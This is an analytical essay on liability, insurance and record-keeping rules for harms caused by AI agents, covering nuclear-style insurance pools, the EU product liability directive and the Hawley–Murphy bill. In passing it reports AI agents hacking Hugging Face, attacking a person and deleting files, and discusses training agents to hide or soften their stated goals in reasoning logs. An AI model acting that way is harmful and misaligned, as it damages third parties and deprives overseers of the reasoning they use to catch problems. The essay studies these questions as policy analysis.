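Nuclear power shows how an industry can insure against a harm that would bankrupt any one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond this, and the Act leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses.

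Nuclear plant operators have a reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at any plant would cost them all money. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI models, with limited strict liability for catastrophes and compulsory insurance to cover it. Trout expects insurers to study the risks and monitor developers, as they do with nuclear plants.

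Keith reports that when the congressional panel discussed a scheme of this kind in October 2026, experts warned that AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are the more serious problem. An insurer that covers 100 firms, each with a 2% chance of causing a $10 million harm, expects to pay $20 million. If the harms are independent, it will almost never have to pay for more than six of them. If all the firms run the same model and one flaw would affect them all, it has a 98% chance of paying nothing and a 2% chance of owing $1 billion. The expected payout is the same in both cases, but a small insurer that would survive the independent harms could not pay $1 billion.

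A cap also recreates, on a larger scale, the problem of the developer with $4 million. If the industry's liability stops at $16 billion, no company has a financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests charging companies for that risk earlier. When a system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company ran. The company could still afford to pay at that stage, but someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

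Compulsory insurance for AI agents was still only a proposal in the autumn of 2026. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that no federal statute on liability for AI agents existed in November. Panels and papers can settle the design of such insurance, but insurers can't set premiums until they know what their customers would owe.

### Records that count against whoever keeps them

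If an AI agent sets itself a harmful intermediate goal, a good record would show which goal it served, whether a person or another agent passed it on, what access the agent used and who approved it. Such records make harm easier to trace and prevent. They also give evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

The worked example shows how this discourages record-keeping. A developer that has spent the $200,000 on care has a 2% chance of causing the harm, and without good records victims trace it to the developer 60% of the time, so the developer expects to pay $120,000. Suppose full records would let victims trace every case, but would also let engineers notice early warnings and cut the probability of harm to 1.5%. The records would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but raise the developer's expected payments to $150,000, so it would save money by keeping fewer records even if storage were free.

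Multiplying damages by 1/0.6 makes this worse if courts do it for every developer. A developer that keeps full records would then pay $16.7 million in every case, or $250,000 on average, while one with poor records would pay $200,000 on average. The extra damages should therefore apply only to firms whose missing records made the harm hard to trace.

OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer's own records can make it look culpable. Outsiders could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts and let investigators read them. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that the law professor Paul Ohm told senators the resulting reports would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout. A competitor's lawyer might conclude that it is safer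 to keep fewer records.

If courts treat an agent's written reasoning as evidence of guilt, even developers who keep every log have a reason to train agents to write less about their goals, or to make those goals sound more innocent. Such training would be worse than deleting files, because engineers use the same reasoning to catch problems. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers, told AP that it is already getting harder to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

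One remedy is a presumption against firms without records. If a court treats the harm as traced whenever the developer should have kept a record and didn't, a developer with poor records expects to pay $200,000 and one with good records $150,000, so keeping records becomes the cheaper option. But the presumption helps only a victim who knows whom to sue, and the person who ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, has stayed anonymous.

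Another remedy is to reward people for reporting. American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential scheme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator. Federal law also keeps National Transportation Safety Board accident reports out of civil suits for damages, although the underlying facts can still be used as evidence. The same division between facts and analysis would suit AI agents. Victims would get the logs, and a company's own analysis of what it did wrong would go to an investigator but could not be used in a lawsuit.

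A direct duty to keep records is simpler than either. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and make them available to users, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). He formally introduced it in July, on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the victims often aren't the users. The supplier with corrupted records, for example, would need access to the logs of somebody else's agent.

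### The European directive

The European Union combines strict liability, disclosure and presumptions. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

The directive gives manufacturers little room to reduce their liability on the grounds that a product acts autonomously. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

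An injured person rarely has the evidence, so Article 9 lets her ask the court for it. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets and can ask for the evidence in a form that people can understand, which matters if the evidence is 70,000 messages between agents.

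Article 10 adds presumptions that the defendant can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it must disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

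This removes much of a firm's incentive to hide logs it already has. The effect on a firm that never kept logs is less clear, because Article 9 covers evidence "at its disposal". A developer could argue that it complied because it had nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, and show that a defect was likely without the records that would show it. A separate duty to keep records would fix this problem.

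The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though member states may exclude it in some circumstances. Where the defence applies, liability depends partly on foreseeability, even though the rule is otherwise strict. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer.

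The directive is narrowest in the harms it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. A woman whose agent wipes her family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. But the supplier in the worked example and Hugging Face are both companies, and the letting agency's tenant lost money, not her own data, so none of them would have a claim even if the events had happened in the EU after the deadline. The directive also mainly concerns manufacturers. Fault-based claims against an operator that gave an agent too much access fall under national law, and the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made them easier.

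### The Hawley–Murphy bill

In American federal law, by contrast, the statute most relevant to agents that break into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking. It requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not bring a charge over these incidents under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thinks there may be room for a charge, since companies now know that their agents can break into computers.

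On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap. It sets different standards for operators and developers, as MeriTalk describes in *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable under the hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

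The developer's standard is a form of negligence, so courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing for hacking ability. Because the standard also includes "reason to know", a developer that avoids the test can still be liable based on what it has read about other developers' agents.

The operator's standard leaves unclear whether the operator or the program has to be reckless. In law, a reckless person is usually one who consciously disregards a serious risk. A court would struggle to find that in a program, for the same reason that it may struggle to find that OpenAI's agents acted "knowingly". Hawley's own account of the plan avoids this problem by requiring recklessness in a person, which courts know how to assess. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his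 newspaper article, in which he writes that users (mostly operators in the sense used here) would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". The threat of prison deters executives at a firm with only $4 million as well as those at a rich one, and nobody can insure against it. But an executive who risks prison while her shareholders collect the profits may refuse a release that would do far more good than harm. She also has a stronger reason to keep warnings out of writing.

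Keith's panellists warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind just because its agent did something unlawful. The bill is consistent with that warning if prosecutors have to prove what the developer knew or should have known about the agent, and what the developer failed to do. But the bill is about hacking, so it would not cover an agent that deletes a tenant's photographs with full permission to delete files.

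Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train agents. This makes financial sense for precautions that cost less than the damages a company would otherwise expect to pay. Companies haven't published what their precautions cost, so it is unknown how many fall into that category.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

The bill had not become law by November, when Dickinson Wright described what would change "if it passes", and several other bills are competing with it. In October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help people like the supplier, who never agreed to any developer's terms. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government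 block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it overrode California's ban on the autonomy defence, victims could gain a federal duty of care but lose a useful state rule.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. They are preparing bills on testing and company liability for the session that begins in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the Hawley–Murphy bill will have to reintroduce it unless the outgoing Congress passes it in its last weeks. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto any that passes. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities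 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. A patchwork of state laws would still affect incentives everywhere, since a developer can't easily sell a carefully tested agent in California and a carelessly tested one in Texas. The developer will probably test to the standards of the strictest large market, provided that market's courts can reach the developer and the developer has the money to pay.
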